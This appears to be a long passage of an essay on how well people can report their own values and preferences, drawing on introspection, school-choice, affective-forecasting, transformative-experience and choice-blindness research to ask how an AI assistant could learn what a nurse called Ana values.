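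Milli and colleagues compared engagement with stated preference on Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (2023). They asked users about tweets from two timelines, one ranked by predicted engagement and the other in chronological order. Across all tweets, users said they wanted slightly more of those in the engagement timeline (64.8%) than in the chronological one (62.6%), and did not want about 13% of the tweets in each.

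For political tweets, the result was reversed. Readers wanted 55.7% of those in the engagement timeline and 59.8% of those in the chronological one. They did not want 22.0% of those in the engagement timeline, a share about a third higher than the 16.2% in the chronological one. So engagement was a tolerable guide overall to what readers said they wanted, but the overall figures do not show that it was a worse guide on politics, where people may reply out of anger.

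Twitter could not have discovered the difference from clicks and replies, because it used those to rank the tweets. The researchers had to ask readers, and they treated the answers as the standard. Someone who believes that people secretly enjoy political arguments could accept all these figures and still conclude that the readers were wrong about themselves.

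## How accurately people report what drives their choices

If the Twitter readers were wrong about which tweets they wanted, their answers were a poor standard for judging the timeline. If the assistant asks Ana why she worked those 16 Saturdays, her explanation is open to the same doubt. It may come from introspective access, which is knowledge of her own mind that doesn't depend on watching her own behaviour, or she may have worked it out much as a friend would. Psychologists have argued about this since the 1970s, and the answer seems to depend on what kind of influence people are asked to report.

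### Explanations that anyone could have given

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 shoppers said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have affected the choice, virtually everyone denied it.

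Nisbett and Wilson argue that when people explain their behaviour, they may be judging which causes seem plausible rather than consulting any memory of how they decided. They base these judgements on general theories that they largely share with the people around them. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the guests may have asked themselves why people enjoy parties, then checked that their worst enemies weren't there. These explanations are right when the real cause is obvious. People can correctly say they liked a pair of stockings because it was sheer, but they are unlikely to recognise that its position on the right influenced them.

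Nisbett tested this idea with Nancy Bellows. Women read an application for a job as a counsellor, in which the researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant had an excellent academic record and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers judged the applicant and then said how each detail had affected their judgements. For judgements of her intelligence, their reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the details' actual effects, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. For judgements of how much they liked her, the correlation was −0.31. Observers who knew only a summary of each detail guessed its effects about as well as the readers reported them, so Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the readers had no special source of information.

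On this view, Ana might say that she works Saturdays for the money simply because money is the usual reason people work. She would be right if money was her reason. But if she would have refused the same shifts had she been asked by email, she might never mention that she was asked by phone.

### Problems with the early experiments

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They had also picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions of what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They accepted that their experiments couldn't show that people are never accurate. Testing that would require unusual steps, such as telling people beforehand to pay attention to how they were thinking.

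Another weakness of the job application experiment is that each reader saw only one version of the application, so nobody knows how she would have judged another. The researchers had to compare average reports with average effects, which can't show whether any particular reader was right about herself. Critics also objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. A reanalysis of this experiment found evidence that the readers did have some access to their own mental processes, and Wilson conceded in 2002 that the original claims had gone too far.

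*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, argues that sceptics have misread the stockings experiment. It says they expect introspection to reveal the causes of a mental process, when its proper target is the process itself. A shopper might accurately report that she compared the four pairs and that the last one seemed the sheerest, without knowing why it seemed so. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it is less help to Ana's assistant, because Ana may remember exactly how she weighed up a shift and still not know that her manager's voice made the shift seem more urgent.

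People can also know what they like without being able to explain it. Lee and Hare (2023), in *Value certainty and choice confidence are multidimensional constructs that guide decision-making*, had 107 people rate snacks and then choose between pairs of them. The researchers picked pairs that were hard to choose between, yet 77% of choices agreed with the ratings, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. So even if Ana explains her choices badly, it may still be worth asking her which of two Saturdays she would prefer.

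### Comparing reported weights with actual choices

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) studied choices in which people weigh several considerations, as Ana does. They analysed data from 1,144 people across five studies. In three of the studies, participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The homes were hypothetical, but participants in the film study had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen.

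Participants then reported how much each attribute had counted and how they had combined them. The researchers worked out the same things from the choices, by finding the weights and the method that best explained them. Older studies had assumed that everyone used the weighted additive rule, the one that Bhatia and colleagues fitted to people's ratings of dilemmas. Only 40% of these participants did. The rest used one or more of three shortcuts:

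- deciding on a single attribute
- giving equal weight to every attribute they cared about
- noting which option was better on each attribute, but not by how much

For each participant, Morris and colleagues calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. They had also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. The average prediction was 0.44. Only three scientists predicted 0.80, and none predicted higher. Senior faculty were the least accurate, with an average prediction of 0.32.

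A correlation can be perfect even if every reported weight is half its true size, so the researchers also measured the average gap between reported and fitted weights. On a scale from −1 to 1, the gap was 0.13 and 0.12 for homes and 0.21 for films. Errors this large would rarely hide what someone cares about most, but they could matter when two considerations have similar weights. If Ana's choices gave her father a weight of 0.55 and pay 0.45, a report that was 0.13 too low for her father would put pay first.

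About half of the participants in the home studies, and 15% in the film study, had an easy task because they relied on a single attribute and only had to name it to get a correlation of 1. Without them, the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. Knowing which attributes they had ignored explained only part of people's accuracy. When the researchers looked at just the three attributes that mattered most to each person, the average correlations were 0.71 and 0.80 for homes and 0.42 for films.

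People were less accurate about their method. In the home studies, 35% and 36% correctly reported which shortcuts they had and hadn't used, and 47% did so in the film study. Someone guessing would be right one time in six. The decision scientists had greatly underestimated people's knowledge of their weights, but their prediction here, 36%, was almost exactly right.

### What observers could not work out

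An accurate report does not prove that someone has introspective access. Ana could notice that she always accepts shifts when the pay is doubled and infer that money matters to her, but anyone who had seen the same choices could infer this too. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

Their own observers had only brief descriptions to go on, but each observer in Morris and colleagues' study watched all 100 choices made by one earlier participant. The observer pressed the same button as the participant each time, then answered the same questions about that person. The researchers paid observers a bonus for accuracy, which the original participants hadn't received.

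The observers still did worse than the people who had made the choices. Their average correlation was about 0.63 for homes, compared with 0.80, and about 0.32 for films, compared with 0.57. They were also less likely to identify the whole method correctly. So people knew something about their choices that careful observers could not infer from the choices themselves or from general knowledge about people.

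That extra knowledge may not have come from introspection. Participants might remember earlier house-hunting or have a theory about themselves, such as that they would hate a small home. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the other person in characteristics such as age and gender. As a stricter test, the researchers suggest using a subtle visual cue, whose effect would be hard to guess, to change how people choose, then checking whether people report the change.

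For Ana's assistant, where her extra knowledge comes from matters less than the fact that she has it. But the experiment does not show that people know their weights better than a statistical model does, because the researchers used a model's weights as the standard of accuracy. They could do this because they had 100 choices per person and had varied all nine attributes. Ana's rota covers only 20 Saturdays, and nobody varied the pay, the weather and her father's health to see how her choices changed, so her own report has more to add.

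### When accurate reports are harder to give

The experiment made accurate reporting easier than it usually is. Participants saw every relevant attribute in a table. The researchers told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. They gave their reports right after choosing. Ana has no such table, and she may have accepted a shift weeks before the assistant asks about it. Reporting how one chose is also different from predicting how a future choice will feel.

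Those conditions help explain why the results differ from those of the stockings experiment. Nisbett and Wilson asked about an influence that nobody would think of as a reason, and hadn't told people to watch their own thinking. Morris and colleagues had, and they asked about attributes that anyone would accept as reasons. Ana could therefore be right about how much her father and her pay count but unaware that she agrees to more when the phone wakes her.

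Morris and colleagues warn that people may find it harder to report what drives their choices when those choices involve other people, because they may not want to know about their social biases or admit to them. In speed dating, for example, Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel found that what people said attracted them to a partner did not predict whom they chose. Ana's choices about her Saturdays involve a lonely father and a demanding manager, so in this respect they are probably more like speed dating than renting a home.

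Accuracy also varied widely between people in the study by Morris and colleagues. Some participants were almost perfectly accurate, and others did worse than chance. Neither reasoning ability, attention nor people's ratings of their own insight reliably predicted how accurate they were. So if Ana tells the assistant that she knows herself well, it has little reason to trust her account more than anyone else's.

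Ana may still be sure of her account. The psychologist Emily Pronin coined the term "introspection illusion" for people's tendency to trust their own introspection too much. People give great weight to introspection when they judge themselves and tend to disregard their own behaviour, but they do the reverse when they judge others. If the assistant showed Ana the count of 16 shifts to 4 visits, she might dismiss it because she knows how she feels about her father, though she would be less likely to accept that defence from her brother.

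### Parents choosing schools

Experiments on school choice give a less favourable picture. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, had people make 14 choices, each among three hypothetical high schools that differed on seven attributes, such as graduation rate and test results. Participants then rated how important each attribute was to them and estimated what percentage of their decisions had depended on it. One of the four studies included only parents whose oldest child was of high-school age.

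In that study, the weights inferred from the parents' choices had an average correlation of 0.39 with their importance ratings and 0.54 with their percentages. Even someone with perfect self-knowledge would not have scored 1, because 14 choices give only a rough measure of anyone's weights. Cash and Oppenheimer simulated parents who applied the stated percentages exactly, and these scored 0.77. The real parents were no more accurate than a general sample of adults.

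These correlations measure something different from the much higher ones for homes. Morris and colleagues tested whether each person knew which attributes had counted most for them. Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and tested whether the people who claimed to give it more weight than others did really gave it more. Suppose one mother says that graduation rates counted for 40% and parents' ratings for 10%, and her choices show 30% and 10%. A second mother says 30% and 10%, and her choices show 40% and 10%. Both know that graduation rates mattered more to them than parents' ratings. But the first mother claims to give graduation rates more weight than the second does, and actually gives them less, which lowers Cash and Oppenheimer's correlation but not Morris and colleagues'.

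The number of choices that would change is easier to interpret. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated which school each parent would pick using the weights they stated and using the weights inferred from their choices. The two picks differed in 16% of choices, and in up to 21% in the other studies. An assistant that picked schools by what parents said would therefore usually agree with one that followed their past choices, partly because a school that is better in most respects comes out ahead under almost any sensible weights. Parents' self-knowledge matters most when each school is better at something different, which is also when they are most likely to want help.

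Agreement did not improve when the researchers replaced four of the original attributes, including the percentage of students from ethnic minorities, with less academic ones such as crime and emotional support, so a lack of candour about ethnicity probably doesn't explain the errors. Adding an overall grade for each school, from A+ to F, did not help either. On average, people gave the grade 12–17% of the weight, depending on the version of the experiment, but reported giving it only 6–12%. They may have thought they were judging the schools on their merits and not noticed how much the grade affected them.

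### What friends can see

Strangers who watched people choose homes and films knew less than the people choosing, but friends have known a person for longer and seen them in more situations. In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), Simine Vazire asked 165 people to rate their own personalities, and asked friends and strangers to rate them too. She then checked the ratings against how the participants did on a set of behavioural tests.

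People were the best judges of their own anxiety and related traits, which are hard for others to see. Friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect, such as intelligence and creativity, where people have a stake in thinking well of themselves. Everyone was about equally good at judging how outgoing someone was. Vazire calls this pattern self–other knowledge asymmetry. In *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn (2004) write that people may be motivated to keep unwelcome thoughts out of mind, which is one way a personal stake could make their self-judgments less accurate.

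Vazire studied traits, not values, so applying her results to Ana takes some guesswork. Ana is probably the best judge of whether the rent keeps her awake at night. Her brother may judge more accurately whether she is a devoted daughter, because a yes would flatter her and he has seen how often she visits. But he can't see how guilty she feels on the Saturdays she works. The assistant could learn something from both of them, if Ana let it ask him.

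### Knowing a weight is not endorsing it

All of these studies of weights test whether people can describe how they chose, but someone can describe this correctly and still regret it. Morris and colleagues asked participants which strategies they thought a person should use for such choices, but did not analyse the answers in their paper. Comparing those answers with the strategies people had used would show more clearly than any of the correlations whether people endorse how they chose.

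A mistaken report can also contain information about someone's values. Suppose a mother says that emotional support counted for 30% of her decision, but her choices show 10%. Her answer misdescribes what she did, but 30% may be the weight she thinks emotional support should have, in which case her choices are at fault. Cash and Oppenheimer allow for both possibilities. They warn that parents may choose schools that don't match their priorities, which treats the choices as the mistake, but also that schools may improve the wrong things if they rely on what parents say, which treats the statements as the mistake.

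Better measurement could show how far apart the two are and give the person a chance to respond, but it would not settle which is mistaken, because that depends on a normative assumption. Ana might accurately tell the assistant that pay has decided how she spent most of her Saturdays this year. If the assistant took this as a statement of her values, it would book more shifts, even though she may have been about to ask for fewer.

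## Values a person cannot state, or will not

Suppose the assistant asks Ana whether she wants her father to move into her flat, and she says she doesn't know. She may know that she doesn't want it but worry that her brother will read the conversation. She may be able to recognize a good arrangement when she sees it but not describe one. She may have no idea because she has never lived with someone who needs care. She may be trying to become a person who would welcome it. Or she may be undecided, so there is nothing yet for the assistant to find out.

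The assistant hears the same answer each time, but asking again in private would help only if she is worried about her brother.

### Preferences people hide

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification in 1987 for misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. The person acts out a preference they don't have, which goes further than keeping quiet. Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) describes how people in communist Eastern Europe joined in vilifying dissidents whom they privately admired. Anyone who judged these people by their words or their actions would have got their views backwards. Ana's record could mislead in the same way if she takes extra shifts to look committed to the ward. Her rota would then match what she tells her manager, but both would misrepresent what she wants.

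Asking for reasons may not help. Kuran points out that people who want to fake a preference convincingly also have to offer facts and arguments that support it. Ana might text her brother that her stairs are too steep for their father, when her real reason is that she doesn't want to live with him. An assistant that read her texts might take this reason at face value and look for a ground-floor flat.

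The usual remedy is privacy, as in a secret ballot. Ana would need to know whether her employer, the company that runs the assistant, or anyone else can read her answers. Researchers can also use a list experiment. They might show one group of nurses four statements and another group the same four plus "I would not want a parent to live with me", and ask only how many statements each nurse agrees with. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.2, about 40% of the second group agree with the extra statement, although no individual has admitted it.

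A psychological model could use that figure, but it would have to assume that Ana resembles the nurses in the study. Even then, it could only estimate a 40% chance that she agrees. A model trained on what people say in public would do worse, because it would learn the preferences they display to others rather than the ones they hold.

### Preferences people can recognise but not describe

In a 1964 obscenity case, US Supreme Court Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he might never succeed in defining hard-core pornography, but "I know it when I see it". He still judged that the film in question didn't qualify.

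Ana might be in the same position if she visited four care homes for her father, rejected the first three and liked the fourth, but couldn't explain why. The assistant should then show her examples, as Blair and colleagues did with their simulated farm worker, and suggest reasons that she can accept or reject.

Other people's experience can help find those reasons. If many daughters who rejected the same three homes later complained about locked doors, the assistant could ask Ana about locked doors. Inferring her reason from theirs without asking would require assuming that people who make the same choices make them for the same reasons. If Ana rejected the homes because they were far from her flat, a model built on that assumption would steer her away from a nearby home that locks its doors at night.

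### Experiences people have not had

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot know some values until they have had a certain experience. Her main example is having a first child. People are supposed to decide whether to have one by imagining what being a parent would be like for them. To choose rationally this way, they need at least a rough idea of how good or bad it would be.

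Paul compares people without children to Mary, a character invented by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a neuroscientist who knows all the science of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She learns what it is like to see red only when she leaves. Until then, she can't tell whether seeing red will delight or frighten her, or how intense the feeling will be. Paul thinks people without children are equally ignorant about parenthood. Babysitting is too different, and descriptions from parents help no more than a description of Vegemite helps someone who has never tasted anything like it. Cautious decision rules, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, don't solve the problem, because they also require a value for each outcome. Paul concludes that nobody can rationally choose whether to have a child on the basis of what they think it would be like.

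Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something they could not have learned without it, and personally transformative if it changes what it is like to be that person, for instance by replacing their core preferences. *Transformative Experience* (Crockett, 2026) lists values and life goals among the things such experiences change. Moving her father in might be transformative for Ana in both ways, although she knows more about what living with him is like than Mary knows about what seeing red is like.

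Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) reply in *Expecting the Unexpected* that people can estimate how good an experience would be without knowing what it is like. Someone who has never been tortured can be confident that they would hate it. In another of their examples, Mary hears about a fairground closet that gives visitors an experience almost nobody has had before. Thousands of people have tried it and all of them valued it greatly, so Mary has good reason to go in. If half of the people who try durian quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating, she can give each outcome a probability of 50% and decide how much risk to take. Dougherty and colleagues add that Paul's argument would rule out rational choice almost everywhere, because nearly any decision might lead to a new experience. Accepting a first date, for example, has a small chance of leading to parenthood.

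This reply seems right about estimates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul answers that people who rely on such reports are not choosing based on what the experience will be like, and that an authentic choice requires them to assign the value themselves. That is a reason for the assistant to leave the decision to Ana, but not to withhold how things turned out for other carers.

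Those reports still have to come from the right people. The encyclopedia describes an argument by the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose half of the people who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who may decline one can't conclude that she has a 50% chance of finding it miraculous. Similarly, using a model to predict how Ana would feel about living with her father means assuming that she has no unusual trait that puts her in a group with different results. It also means allowing for the fact that people who took a parent in were probably keener on the idea than those who didn't. In 2015 Paul thought that research on parents was too crude to tell individuals which group they would end up in, and suspected that better data would be of limited help.

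Another difficulty is that the experience may change what people want. Suppose 80% of carers say afterwards that they are glad. Some may have discovered that caring suited them all along, while others may have come to want what they now have. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes predicting a person's later preferences from such statistics, then taking a weighted combination of their past, present and predicted preferences. According to the encyclopedia, Paul objects that this treats Ana's future self as though she were somebody else. The method also requires a normative assumption about how much Ana's present reluctance should count against her later gladness.

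### How well people predict their feelings

Psychologists have tested a less dramatic version of Paul's claim by studying people's predictions of how they will feel, which Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert call affective forecasting. In a 1998 study, they and their colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the first few years after a university gave or refused them tenure, a permanent post. On a seven-point scale, the professors predicted about 5.9 if they got it and 3.4 if they didn't. Former assistant professors who had been through the decision within the previous five years rated their happiness at about 5.2 if they had got tenure and about 4.7 if they hadn't, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

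The professors were right about which outcome was better but greatly overestimated the difference. Because the study compared different people, it couldn't show how wrong any one person was. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that much of this kind of error comes from the questions, because people may predict how they will feel when they think about the event, while researchers later ask how they feel in general. Wilson and Gilbert disputed this, and the size of the error remains contested.

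If people exaggerate in a predictable direction, a model can correct for it. Other people's reactions can also predict what a person will enjoy better than the person's own imagination can. In a 2009 experiment by Gilbert and colleagues, women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's profile and photograph, while others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. The women who saw the other woman's rating had roughly half the average error, yet most of the women thought the profile would be more useful.

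For Ana, this suggests that the assistant should look for reports from nurses who have taken in a parent, as well as asking her to imagine it. It would have to assume that she would react as they did. That assumption is safer for a speed date with a fellow student than for years of caring for a parent. The assistant would also be predicting how happy she would be, which is not the same as what she values. A professor who recovers quickly from losing tenure may still think the research mattered more than how they now feel.

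### Values people are still acquiring

In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people often acquire new values gradually, by working towards them, whereas Paul writes as though they face a single choice between their present self and an unknown one. One of Callard's examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to learn to love classical music. She has some sense that there is more to the music than she can hear, and she wants to hear it. She is therefore after more than a good grade, though she can't be acting on a full grasp of the music's value, because she doesn't love it yet.

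Callard calls reasons like these proleptic, meaning they anticipate a value the person doesn't yet fully grasp. An aspirant thinks her present reasons are inadequate and expects to understand later what she was doing all along. This differs from ambition, in which people pursue something whose value they think they already understand.

Aspiration is a problem for both ways of learning values. Suppose Ana takes her father to the opera every month because he loves it and she hopes to love it too. Her AI assistant could ask whether she enjoys opera, and she would truthfully say no, or it could look at her behaviour and find that she checks her phone during the performance. Either way, it might stop booking tickets. It would do better to ask what she is trying to learn to care about, protect the time for it, and ask again in a few months.

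A model could estimate from other people's experience how often beginners come to love opera and what helped them. To apply this to Ana, it would have to assume that she is aspiring to love opera, not just keeping her father company, and that she would consider coming to love it an improvement rather than just getting used to it. Only Ana can provide much evidence about either assumption, and she may be unsure herself.

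Values also change when nobody is trying to change them. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson reported six studies with more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In one, people rated the importance of ten basic values, then either recalled how they would have answered ten years earlier or predicted how they would answer ten years later. At every age, people predicted less change than those a decade older reported. For example, 30-year-olds expected to change less than 40-year-olds said they had. The gap shrank with age.

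Critics object that the researchers didn't follow the same people over time, and that people may misremember their past selves. But asking about things that are easier to remember, such as a best friend or favourite food, gave a similar result. Another objection is that a person's single best guess can hide a change they expect. Suppose someone rates tradition at 4 and is sure that in ten years they will rate it at either 3 or 5, with equal odds. Their best single guess is 4, so they would seem to expect no change even though they were certain of changing by a point.

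One of the studies is less open to that objection. People said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but other people would pay only $80 to see a band now that had been their favourite ten years ago. Someone who expects their tastes to change in some unknown direction should pay less for the future concert. But the two concerts differ in other ways, since a band that was popular ten years ago may be past its best.

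Even if the illusion is smaller than it looks, the assistant should record when Ana told it something and check again, especially before acting on a preference several years old. Data on other people could suggest how much someone of her age is likely to change, but wouldn't show in which direction Ana will change. If the data compare age groups, the estimate also assumes that today's 30-year-olds will come to resemble today's 40-year-olds.

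### Questions that have no answer yet

In a 1945 lecture, Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between staying with his mother, who lived for him, and leaving to fight with the Free French. Sartre thought no moral theory could decide the matter. He also thought the student couldn't settle it by asking himself whether he loved his mother enough to stay, because staying was part of what would make that true.

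Chang's *Transformative Choices* distinguishes choices that change people through a later event, such as the birth of a child, from choices that change people in the act of choosing. If Ana's decision is the kind that changes her as she makes it, she can't know beforehand whether she puts her father before her independence, because deciding will settle that. The assistant can give her time, facts and a way to change her mind. It shouldn't assume that her first answer reveals a value she already held, since the question may have prompted her to construct that answer.

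A model could use the decisions of people like her to predict what she will decide. But treating that prediction as her value would mean assuming that the answer already exists. If the assistant acted on the prediction, for example by giving notice on her father's flat, it would have made the decision for her.

### What a fully informed person would want

One philosophical proposal that might address several of these gaps at once defines what is good for a person as what they would want if they were fully informed. Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) illustrates its appeal with a thirsty man who no longer wants to drink from a glass once he learns that it contains poison. His new desire seems better than his old one because he is better informed. The proposal also covers experiences people haven't had. In Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), for example,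 someone has never tried pineapple but would love its taste.

The philosopher Peter Railton refined the idea. In his version, something is good for Ana if her fully informed self, thinking about Ana's situation, would want her to want it (as stated in Shemmer, 2011, *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*). The extra step is necessary because a fully informed Ana would have no reason to revise for her exam herself, but would want the real Ana to revise.

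Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. To compare the lives open to her, Ana's informed self would need to know what each is like from the inside. *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of the argument by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, describes two ways she might do this. She could live the lives one after another and remember them all. But by the time she tried caring for her father, she would already have lived without him, so she couldn't experience taking him in with no idea of what is coming. She could instead forget each life before starting the next, so that each would be fresh. But she might then judge the same life differently from within each of them, and someone would have to explain how to combine the verdicts.

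According to Murphy (1999), Sobel also thinks that the limits this proposal removes help shape people's capacity to value things. Ana's Saturdays matter to her partly because she has so few, and someone who had lived a thousand lives might not see the problem.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, asks how anyone could compare what they would love and hate as each of the different people they might become, such as an artist or a businesswoman. One of two objections that Norlin (1995) separates in his review of her paper is that people may not care what their informed selves want. For example, a tactless woman may point out her friends' faults. Her informed self would need empathy to fully understand their discomfort, but the woman herself may lack it and be unmoved by that self's advice.

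Rosati's other objection is that there may be no single point of view from which someone could appreciate all the lives. Fully appreciating a life of sympathy for others takes a different kind of person from fully appreciating a life of resolute obtuseness. An adviser who could do both would have to change character so completely that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Flavours of ice cream are easier to choose between because trying one doesn't turn someone into a different person.

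According to Gwern's outline, Gerald Beaulieu replies that an adviser with enough memory could appreciate differing points of view, and Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives in pairs and accepting a rough ranking. But the best reply is probably to require less of the adviser. Norlin points out that Rosati's objections apply to a person who knows everything about her options, not to one who knows everything she is capable of knowing. Murphy makes a similar suggestion. Gwern adds that Sobel's argument requires a judge who never makes mistakes, which is more than we ask of any other method. An assistant can ask what an informed Ana would want and treat the answer as a fallible guide to her values rather than a definition of them.

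The more modest version works well when Ana is wrong about a fact, such as whether she needs the extra pay for her rent. It helps less with experiences she hasn't had, because it drops the requirement that made the proposal seem to cover them. Even a perfect adviser would have this limit. Shemmer argues that what an informed self could reasonably want a person to want depends on what that self could reliably convey to the person, and Ana's future self might be unable to explain to her what caring for her father is like.

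A language model asked to answer as a fully informed Ana would have to guess how each fact or experience would change her, based on how other people have changed. It would also have to assume which changes count as learning. If a year of caring for her father left Ana with no wish to see her friends, she might say she had learned what mattered, while her friends might say she was exhausted.

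## Whether asking reveals values or changes them

Asking Ana about her values and modelling her psychology both assume that she already has values to find. Many psychologists think that people often have no preference until someone asks, and then put together a "constructed preference" from whatever the question brings to mind. If Ana has never compared a visit to her father with £200, she may give the assistant a sincere and confident answer that she formed only when asked. Her rota has the same problem, because each shift was her answer to a question from her manager, who chose when and how to ask it.

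### Two answers about the same bets

The classic evidence comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets such as these:

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

On average, the safe bet pays 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95, and the long shot pays 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would accept for it. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it than for the long shot.

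Instead, 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Few ever put a higher price on the safe bet after choosing the long shot. The students rated the strength of their preferences at about 3 out of 4, whether or not their prices later contradicted them, so they weren't choosing at random between bets they liked equally. In a smaller experiment, 14 students played for real money, and the researcher reminded them of their earlier answers before they gave their final ones. They still priced the long shot higher in about 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet.

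Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who name a price for a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards. In the first experiment, participants didn't adjust far enough, and asked on average $3.56 more for the long shots than the bets were worth. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. Another experiment supports this explanation, since the size of the possible win affected only people's prices and the size of the possible loss affected only their choices. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports that Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals in Las Vegas.

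Lichtenstein also interviewed a student who had chosen a safe bet over a long shot three times, but priced the safe bet at 400 points and the long shot at 550. In the transcript, she shows him how he could lose points this way. He would give her 550 points for the long shot, swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and sell that back to her for 401. He would then have 149 fewer points, and they could repeat the trades. The student agreed that his answers were inconsistent, but he found it hard to give up either his choice or his prices. He didn't think he would be happier playing the long shot, and lowering its price to 399 to match his choice didn't seem right to him either.

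Ana could give conflicting answers for similar reasons. If the assistant asks whether she would rather see her father or work, she may think first of her father. If it asks what each Saturday is worth in pounds, she may think first of the shift, because she knows what it pays and has no such figure for the visit.

According to *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the psychologist Paul Slovic concluded from such findings in 1995 that people don't have complete rankings of their options for a question to reveal. They build a preference from whichever considerations seem relevant, and the way someone asks affects which ones do. People also choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% death rate.

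On this view, neither of the student's answers is truer than the other. A good psychological model might predict both by learning that questions about price draw his attention to the possible win. But an assistant placing a bet for him would still need a normative assumption to decide which answer to act on.

### Defending a choice one did not make

If people explained their choices by consulting settled preferences, they should notice when someone misreports a choice to them. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. According to Wu, people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness. Lars Hall and colleagues (2012) altered people's answers to a survey about moral issues. People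 noticed between a third and a half of the changes, and some defended the opposite of what they had said.

A false report can also change what people want. Wu cites later experiments in which people then chose in line with the swapped faces, and altered answers to political questions changed how people intended to vote.

Wu applied the method to the feedback that developers use to train chatbots. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies and explained half of their choices. Four times per worker, the page showed the reply they had rejected under a heading that said they had selected it. The workers reported only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One worker had preferred a reply that explained why people associate Lucifer with Venus. When shown the rejected reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

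However, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Nine of them reported nothing during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Some explanations also drew on the reply the person had originally chosen. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant stated that the reply on the page wasn't the one they had selected. Someone who suspected a misclick and carried on would count as not having detected the swap.

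The result also doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. Participants had read two short, unfamiliar replies, could then see only one of them, and had little to gain by objecting. They may have chosen for a good reason and forgotten which reply it applied to. Many of the pairs were probably also close in quality, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, little better than guessing. Someone who thinks two replies are about equally good can honestly praise either. People noticed more of the changes in the survey of moral attitudes, presumably because they had held those views before taking it.

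Ana would probably object if the assistant wrongly told her she had said that pay matters more than her father. But if it misremembered which of two December schedules she had picked, she might well explain why she liked the one she had rejected. This weakens one argument for asking, that a person can catch misreadings by checking the assistant's summary. Ana's agreement is good evidence that a summary is right on subjects she has thought about, but much weaker evidence on close decisions about unfamiliar options.

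### Weak, constructed and absent preferences

An unstable answer can have several causes, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers of AI systems treat them too much alike. Someone with a weak preference might choose A over B in 75% of situations, and a system can reasonably learn from that. A system can also learn something about what a person cares about from a preference constructed while answering, but that preference depends on which considerations the question brought up. Sometimes the person has no preference and answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse described such answers in 1964, after finding that on several issues people's answers had little to do with their earlier answers to the same question.

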